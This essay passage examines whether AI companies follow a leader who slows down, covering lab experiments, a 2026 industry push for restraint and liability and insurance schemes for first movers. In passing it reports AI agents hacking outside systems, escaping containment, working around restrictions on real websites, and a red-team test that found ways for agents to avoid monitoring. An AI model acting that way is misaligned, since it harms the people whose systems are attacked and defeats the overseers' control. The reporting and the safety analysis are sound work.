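*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) combined the data from 14 such experiments. On average, players contributed 51% of their tokens in groups with a leader and 38% in groups without one. Leaders gave 60% and followers 48%. For each extra token the leader gave, each follower gave about 0.7 more. Another review, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), found that followers gave about 79% as much as the leader.

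Leaders therefore earn less than their followers, but they don't necessarily lose by leading. In the four-player game, contributing an extra token costs the leader 0.6 of a token. If the three followers each respond by adding 0.7 of a token, she gets back 3 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.84. She breaks even if each follower adds half a token. Eichenseer reports that leaders usually do about as well as an average player in a game without a leader, yet few people want to lead. The 0.7 may overstate a leader's influence, because leaders adjust to what their followers did in earlier rounds.

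Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Who Makes a Good Leader?*, found that groups did best under cooperative leaders. Those leaders were also more optimistic about their followers, partly because they assumed other people were like themselves. A careful AI company could easily make the mistake of assuming that its competitors are as careful as it is.

### An experiment with pollution

Restraint in AI is more like refraining from pollution than giving to a common pot. *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) reports a pollution-like game played by twelve groups of five. Each player divided 20 tokens between a clean project and a dirty one. A token in the dirty project earned the player 0.2 more than a token in the clean one, but cost each of the other four 0.1. Each group played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Followers put 13%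 less into the dirty project when a leader set a good example, but the leaders did not recover the full cost of setting it.

The leaders' good examples were partly staged, because the experimenters had secretly told them to put no more than 6 of their 20 tokens into the dirty project, according to a companion report, *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000). In the companion experiment, which had nine groups, the leaders chose for themselves and put in an average of 15.9 tokens, only slightly less than their followers' 16.2. For each token a leader held back, each follower held back about 0.28. The leader needed each follower to hold back 0.5 to break even, so she recovered only a little over half of what she lost by holding back.

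Even when the experimenters made restraint free for the leader, she put 12.3 tokens into the dirty project. Her followers responded less, at about 0.15 per token compared with 0.28, perhaps because they saw that she was giving nothing up, though the difference could be due to chance.

### From students to companies

An executive who answers to shareholders for billions of dollars may be less moved by fairness than a student given 20 tokens in an experiment. The 384 participants in Rivas and Sutter's study were students who earned an average of 14 euros, and students in the pollution experiments could earn up to about 2.7 times an hourly wage. Almost all the studies in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's review took place at European universities, and the two economists call for more diverse samples.

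The games also leave out competition. A follower who contributes less than the leader saves a few tokens, but an AI company that takes less care than a rival may win that rival's customers. And the players saw exactly what everyone had contributed, while companies can hide how much testing they skip. These differences suggest that companies will follow a leader less closely than students do. But a few large companies that expect to deal with one another for years have more reason to protect their reputations than strangers who meet for an hour. Some evidence from outside the laboratory also shows people following a leader. Rivas and Sutter mention that donors often give more after a charity announces a gift from someone well known.

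The size of the response in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much AI companies would respond. The general pattern is more likely to carry over, with followers matching only part of what a leader does and matching more when someone can punish them for falling short.

### When a company can act alone

Suppose a precaution delays the leader by *d* weeks, its closest rival matches a fraction *m* of that delay, and the leader is *L* weeks ahead. The leader stays in front if

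*d*(1 − *m*) < *L*.

Suppose a leader is three weeks ahead and a precaution would delay it by eight. If the rival matches 70% of the delay, as students did with tokens in the public-goods games, the leader loses 2.4 weeks to the rival and stays ahead. If the rival matches 28%, as in the pollution game, the leader loses 5.8 weeks and falls behind. At the 5% implied by Gan's model, it loses 7.6 weeks. Matching tokens in a game differs from matching weeks of delay, so these rates only illustrate how much depends on the rival's response. A two-week precaution would leave the leader ahead even if the rival didn't slow down at all.

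Precautions that take little or no time, such as reading agents' logs or warning others about an escape, easily meet this condition. A company three weeks ahead can also take two weeks for outside testing and stay ahead, but it can't do this before every release unless it can rebuild its lead in between.

The condition is too strict in one respect. A company that falls behind may still have reduced the danger from its own systems, as in Gan's model, and a law could reasonably require it to do so even if it loses the lead. But if several careless rivals are close together, as in the example with three teams, the public may gain little. To delay for several months, a leader that is only weeks ahead needs its rivals to slow down too, and needs a way to check that they have.

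## The 2026 attempt by leading companies to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American developers said publicly that they should all slow down. The next twelve weeks offer a messy test of whether rivals follow when a leader holds back.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He had hoped that developers would compete to be safe, in a "race to the top", but now thought such competition was not enough.

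*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied within an hour that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

The same events had alarmed all of the companies, so their quick agreement may not show that one influenced the others. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's report that some users had tried to get Claude's help with research useful for biological weapons. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had also just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

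OpenAI had taken a similar position days before the essay appeared. Its head of global affairs wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August.

### What each company promised to do alone

Amodei's plan had three parts, and Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first, which was to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

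The second part required leading companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. The third required agreement with China. Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

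Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slowed down but fears that if it slows down first, a rival will take advantage. American antitrust law may also be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

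Altman also said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. Progress would still be rapid, he said, but slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety documentation take substantial resources. By that definition, almost any resource-intensive precaution counts as pacing, and outsiders can't easily tell how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. If that lead is three months, as the December benchmark comparison suggests, and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead disappears in six months. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would have less to copy.

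### Trump, Zuckerberg and Sacks

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. So did President Trump, whose administration did not want to lose the American lead over China.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit. A company that believes its own warnings should take precautions that require little sacrifice anyway, so failing to take them would be fair evidence for Sacks's charge. Refusing a long delay would be weak evidence, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still judge that slowing down alone would achieve little, as Gan's model of the race implies.

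### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed a short document at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta and Musk for xAI. The other three were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of control:

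1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

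According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

None of the four layers requires a company to slow down, and their requirements are the same for first movers and followers. Amazon, which by December had the best American open-weight model, was not a signatory.

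Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For instance, a company could hire an auditor and show it very little. Londono (2026) is more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He sees a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks important questions remain open.

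### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the ordinary sense, this means the companies made a promise and ought to keep it. The promise adds a special obligation to their existing duty not to harm people.

Who can release the companies from the promise depends on whom they made it to. Trump could release them if they made it only to him, and they could agree to drop it if they made it to one another. But the text refers to building trust with customers and the public, which suggests that they owe it to the public as well, and the public has no simple way to release them. Breaking the promise would also damage a company's reputation. Anthropic accepted that kind of damage in February when it dropped its general promise to pause.

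The accord may also have some legal effect. Six major companies have now put in writing that a responsible developer has outside audits and board oversight. Someone injured by a developer that had neither could cite the accord as evidence that the industry considered these precautions reasonable. The first layer is especially demanding because it requires companies to "ensure" that their models don't hack in unintended ways. Under a literal reading, a company breaks that promise whenever its agents break into a hospital's computers, even if the company was careful. But a court would be unlikely to impose strict liability because of one word in a voluntary document.

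The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball points out, not the commission.

### Pauses and containment

On the day of the signing, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause began on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on October 1. It did not extend to OpenAI's products. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing the company introduced a personal assistant and other tools designed to work more independently. During Altman's speech at the event, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal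 safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The rules that followed may matter more than the eleven-day pause itself. OpenAI said in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

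Anthropic took a similar step after accidents of its own, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 9, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

The table compares the main steps. Each company took them without an agreement that binds its rivals.

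| Step | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Did a rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | The Hugging Face attack and early results from its Astra model | Two weeks | No known case |
| Anthropic promises access for embedded evaluators (September 12) | Amodei's alarm at the speed of progress | No end date | Yes, OpenAI made the same promise within days |
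| OpenAI puts off selling shares to the public (September 12) | Safety work that Altman said was easier for a private company | At least through 2026 | No, Anthropic went public in November |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's internet access | September 20 to October 1 | No known case |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations (October) | Claude's actions on real websites | No known end date | Partly, since OpenAI cut off access during frontier training |

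The only clear case of one company matching another involved a promise, which demands much less than a pause. Companies mostly took more demanding steps after accidents of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with similar rules on internet access, but for different reasons, so the similarity is weak evidence that either copied the other.

The promise about evaluators could still be valuable. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes a three-week test by two outside researchers. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Permanent evaluators could presumably find more if the company gave them access.

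### New models in October and November

The companies kept releasing models. Meta launched a frontier model in October, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second, behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

These releases don't prove that the September statements were empty, because training and testing a model can take months and much of the work on the November models probably came before Amodei's essay. They also don't show that anyone slowed down, because the companies' original schedules aren't public. Twelve weeks is too short for a change in the pace of research to show up reliably in finished products.

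METR had a more direct view of Anthropic's progress because the company gave it internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic was therefore moving unusually fast a month after calling for a slowdown, though it might have moved even faster without its new precautions.

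A company's releases also show only part of what it has built. On November 24 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

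Keeping a model internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would do little about agents that escape, and the company could still use the model to build stronger ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Judging whether either company is actually slowing down requires tracking its unreleased models, which is a good argument for embedded evaluators.

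In November, Amodei was still looking to governments to set the harder limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among the proposals and complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

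### Sincere restraint or commercial strategy?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It did so on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record. A general slowdown could help a leader keep its position, and expensive safety rules burden small competitors more.

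The companies also had political reasons to sound cautious. The midterm elections were less than two months away, data centers were unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Basu notes that OpenAI, despite deciding to stay private, was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

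The best evidence that the companies were sincere is what they gave up. OpenAI stopped important work twice and accepted the continuing cost of monitoring. AI stocks fell after the September statements, which suggests that investors took the possibility of a slowdown seriously. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weaker evidence because companies have a legal reason to disclose serious risks before selling shares.

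Protecting Anthropic's lead also can't explain why OpenAI and Google supported the idea, because a freeze would have left them behind. Fear of harsher laws and real alarm are both better explanations. Axios found worries among employees, which makes real alarm more plausible, though executives may not share those worries.

A company can have both motives, and either one equally protects the people a contained agent would otherwise have attacked. The motive should matter more when caution becomes expensive and attracts less attention. A company that slowed down mainly to avoid a crackdown has less reason to continue once the political pressure eases, and by early December only a month had passed since the midterms.

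## Who should bear the costs of going first

A company that pauses a training run or builds a new safeguard before its rivals bears the cost alone. Whether that is fair depends partly on how much it gains from going first. If going first is very profitable, the company can pay for extra care out of its profits, in line with the principle that those who benefit most should contribute most. If pioneers usually lose money, a heavier duty could lead to fewer useful inventions or leave pioneers too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

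### First in line at the regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, before American hospitals can buy them. Its records can be used to measure one part of a pioneer's burden, the wait for approval. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 approved devices submitted between 1977 and 2007. Stern compared the first device in each of the FDA's narrow categories with the first one submitted after the pioneer's approval, allowing for differences in year, manufacturer, medical specialty and eligibility for faster review. Pioneers waited about 34%, or 7.2 months, longer. Later entrants had no measurable disadvantage.

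Stern estimates that having money tied up for that long adds about 7% to the cost of developing a device. She also estimates that the delay costs a pioneer about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue, but this figure is rougher because it relies on one manufacturer's sales. In return, the pioneer has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years.

Stern found little evidence that first products waited longer because regulators needed time to understand an unfamiliar technology. Among heart devices, the first product in a new category waited longer even when the FDA had already approved very similar products in other categories. Written instructions from the FDA seem to have mattered more. Companies began applying to sell drug-coated stents in 2002, but the FDA didn't publish its criteria for them until 2008, after it had approved four. When it published criteria for nine categories of heart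 device, approval times fell by about six months. Only 15 of the applications came after the new criteria, so the exact figure is uncertain.

If Stern is right, the burden on pioneers came largely from the regulator's uncertainty about what to ask for. A government could spare the first AI company some of that burden, without lowering the standard, by publishing its tests before anyone applies. This is easier for a danger that experts already expect, such as hacking, than for one that nobody has thought of.

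The delay may also affect who goes first. Depending on the definition, small private firms without a rich parent company made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers. The samples are small, so this is suggestive. Earlier entrants get slightly faster approval for drugs, the opposite of the pattern for devices, perhaps because drug trials follow a standard format.

### When liability encourages invention

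A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent safer products, but it also has less money for inventing anything. In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that the first effect was usually stronger. At average liability costs, companies devoted about 15% more of their resources to research than they otherwise would have, but at very high costs the effect reversed. The study compared different companies at one time, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

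Private aircraft are an example of very high liability. According to Viscusi, accident victims or their families sued the manufacturers in 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. By the 1990s American production had almost stopped, even though flying in small planes had become safer.

Liability can also do damage by reaching the wrong company. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had earned a total of a few thousand dollars in revenue from the material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

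DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the center of the lawsuits, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. The shortage of materials is a likely cause, because American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

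Galasso and Luo think AI could have the same problem, because a few large companies supply a general-purpose product to many small ones. A frontier developer that could lose billions over a startup's medical app might stop serving medical startups. But DuPont sold an ordinary material and left testing to its customers. A frontier developer designs and tests its model, and can watch how customers use it if it runs the model as an online service. An exemption as broad as the 1998 one would therefore excuse the company with the most control.

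Lawsuits against the manufacturer itself seem to do less lasting damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category concerned. The decline did not spread to other categories, applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the newer devices were safer. But the litigation lasted about seven years on average, which is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT is only four years old.

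Liability can also partly replace advance approval. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some medical devices, new products increased, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, but severe injuries and other serious events did not. These events declined for mature technologies and where liability was greater. Because the first mover's technology is the least mature, this finding better supports letting followers skip some checks than letting the first mover skip them.

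### Do pioneers earn it back?

A pioneer can gain experience before anyone else, hire the best people and win customers who later find it a nuisance to switch. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) also describes four advantages for followers, who can use what the pioneer paid to develop, wait until it is clear what works and what people will buy, enter when a new technology replaces the old one, and exploit a pioneer's slowness to change. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a later chapter by the same two, criticizes other writers for treating the pioneer's advantages almost as "a birthright".

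Early studies made pioneers look more successful than they were because they counted many companies that had entered after the real pioneer failed, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tried to avoid this mistake by using old records for about 50 kinds of product. Almost half of the true pioneers had failed. Early market leaders did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

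The short history of chatbots is mixed too. OpenAI gained an enormous audience by releasing ChatGPT first, but by November 2026 Anthropic, which released its chatbot later, had the top-ranked public model.

It would be fairer to require the same precautions of first movers whatever they earn, and to collect money for shared costs later, from the companies that turn out to be profitable. Charging every first mover at the start would be a mistake, because many will never make the profits they were charged for.

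### Safety research that everyone can use

Suppose a study of how agents escape would cost $40 million and save each of five AI companies $15 million in expected accident costs. The study is worth $75 million to the five together, but no company would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $8 million and gains $7 million overall. Yet each would gain more by letting the other four pay. This is the free-rider problem, and it is worst for a first mover, which has to do the research before it knows whether anyone else will need it.

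In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects AI companies to do too little safety research because the costs come early and much of the benefit goes to rivals. A jointly funded laboratory would spread the cost. But the most useful findings may come from a company's failures and unreleased models, which it least wants rivals to see. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a member might keep its best work to itself.

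Another approach is to make followers pay for the safety work they use. Under American pesticide law, a company that relies on a competitor's safety studies must offer to pay for them if they are less than 15 years old, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two can't agree. An AI law could do the same when a follower avoids expensive testing by relying on the first mover's assessment, as the EU's Code of Practice sometimes allows. But charging for safety knowledge could slow its spread, so a warning that a common type of containment has failed should be free.

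### Character.AI's bankruptcy

People who have already been hurt need someone who can pay them, and sharing the cost of research doesn't provide that. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Character.AI, which families had sued in *Garcia* and similar cases, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million and planned an auction starting from Disney's $20 million bid. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) says the bid was for a permanent, non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property.

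The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on court filings and 404 Media's reporting, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In its filing, the company called itself "a first in kind" AI entertainment platform. Investors had valued it at $1 billion three years earlier.

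By mid-October it was unclear what would happen to the remaining lawsuits. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders that hold collateral, and they share what is left with other creditors. Suppose the sale brings in $20 million and the company owes $50 million to creditors of equal rank, so each gets 40 cents on the dollar. If injured users then win another $50 million in court, everyone gets 20 cents.

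Some of the families had also sued Google, much as Vitek's patients turned to DuPont. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. To save money, Character.AI had stopped developing its own models and was adapting openly available ones. When a startup like this fails, the developer of the underlying model may be the only company left to sue.

### The nuclear industry's pool

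Private insurers in the 1950s would not cover the largest accident that a nuclear reactor might cause, because they had no record from which to estimate the risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now works in layers:

1. Each plant's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs, paid over several years. With about 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $15 billion.
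3. The law caps liability at the total of the first two layers. If the damage is greater, Congress has to decide what else to do for the victims.

The insurance covers anyone who is legally responsible, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whose part failed. After a serious enough accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, which makes their liability close to strict. Insurers paid about $71 million after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators have never had to contribute to the second layer.

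When the nuclear liability scheme began in 1957, there were hardly any reactors, so the government promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. Operators' contributions replaced that promise as more reactors opened. A first mover in AI would likewise have few followers to share its losses with at the start.

One weakness is that operators contribute the same amount per reactor however safe their plants are. Another is that $15 billion may be far too little, since the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. A pool of AI companies would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool has reactors.

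Many other countries make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault, up to a cap, and bar claims against anyone else. Trout thinks that confining liability to one party works well with insurance. Under such a rule for AI, victims could sue only the developer, which would have to carry insurance, and startups and hospitals using its models could not be ruined by the developer's mistakes. But a hospital that used a model recklessly would pay nothing unless the law let the developer recover the money from it. The cap would also weaken the developer's incentive to limit the size of a disaster, as a company's limited wealth already does.

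### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that when a frontier company causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier companies should cover the remainder. American states already have a similar arrangement for failed insurance companies. Riskier AI companies would pay larger shares, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue from AI.

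Suppose company A's model causes $100 billion of damage, and A can pay only $30 billion before it goes bankrupt. Four rivals, B to E, have risk shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Who bears the loss | Ordinary liability | Friedman's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Company B | $0 | $28 billion |
| Company C | $0 | $21 billion |
| Company D | $0 | $14 billion |
| Company E | $0 | $7 billion |
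| Victims and taxpayers | $70 billion | $0 |

The scheme also gives the rivals a reason to prevent the disaster. Suppose an inspection of A would cut the yearly chance of this accident from 1% to 0.5%, reducing everyone's combined expected losses by $500 million a year. Under ordinary liability, A saves only $150 million of that, so it would refuse to pay more than $150 million for the inspection. Under Friedman's scheme, the four rivals together save the other $350 million, so they would have reason to pay for the inspection if A didn't.

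However, they would need A's permission to look inside, and A might reasonably suspect them of wanting its secrets. The formula is also weak because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care. A large, careful leader could therefore owe more for a rival's accident than a small, reckless company would. The money might also disappear when victims need it, because a catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably drive down the value of all of them. If E were then worth only $5 billion, someone else would have to pay the other $2 billion.

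Friedman accepts that his scheme can't eliminate catastrophic risk or solve every coordination problem. The scheme is also hard on a company that did nothing wrong. Company D might have spent years on safety and still owe $14 billion. Making D pay is most justified if D had a real chance to inspect A beforehand.

### An insurer that the companies own

Insurance can create what economists call moral hazard, because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Insurers can counter this by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, making them bear part of each loss or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance with these measures can leave the public safer than no insurance, particularly from catastrophes, whose risk companies tend to underestimate. But ordinary policies often exclude catastrophic losses.

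Trout proposes that the government require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, since it would then be judging itself. He and two colleagues develop the idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). Their mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's accidents and pool money for safety research. All three work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

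A mutual insurer could charge a first mover more for an untested kind of system and reduce the premium as experience accumulated. Followers would then contribute to research that the first mover might otherwise have paid for alone. The first premium would be hard to set because there would be no past losses to base it on. The largest members could also write standards that suit themselves and keep new competitors out.

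With only five or six members, the mutual insurer might not survive one very large claim. The government would probably have to promise to cover losses above some amount, as it did for the first nuclear reactors. It charged their operators a fee for that promise, and it could charge the first AI companies one too.
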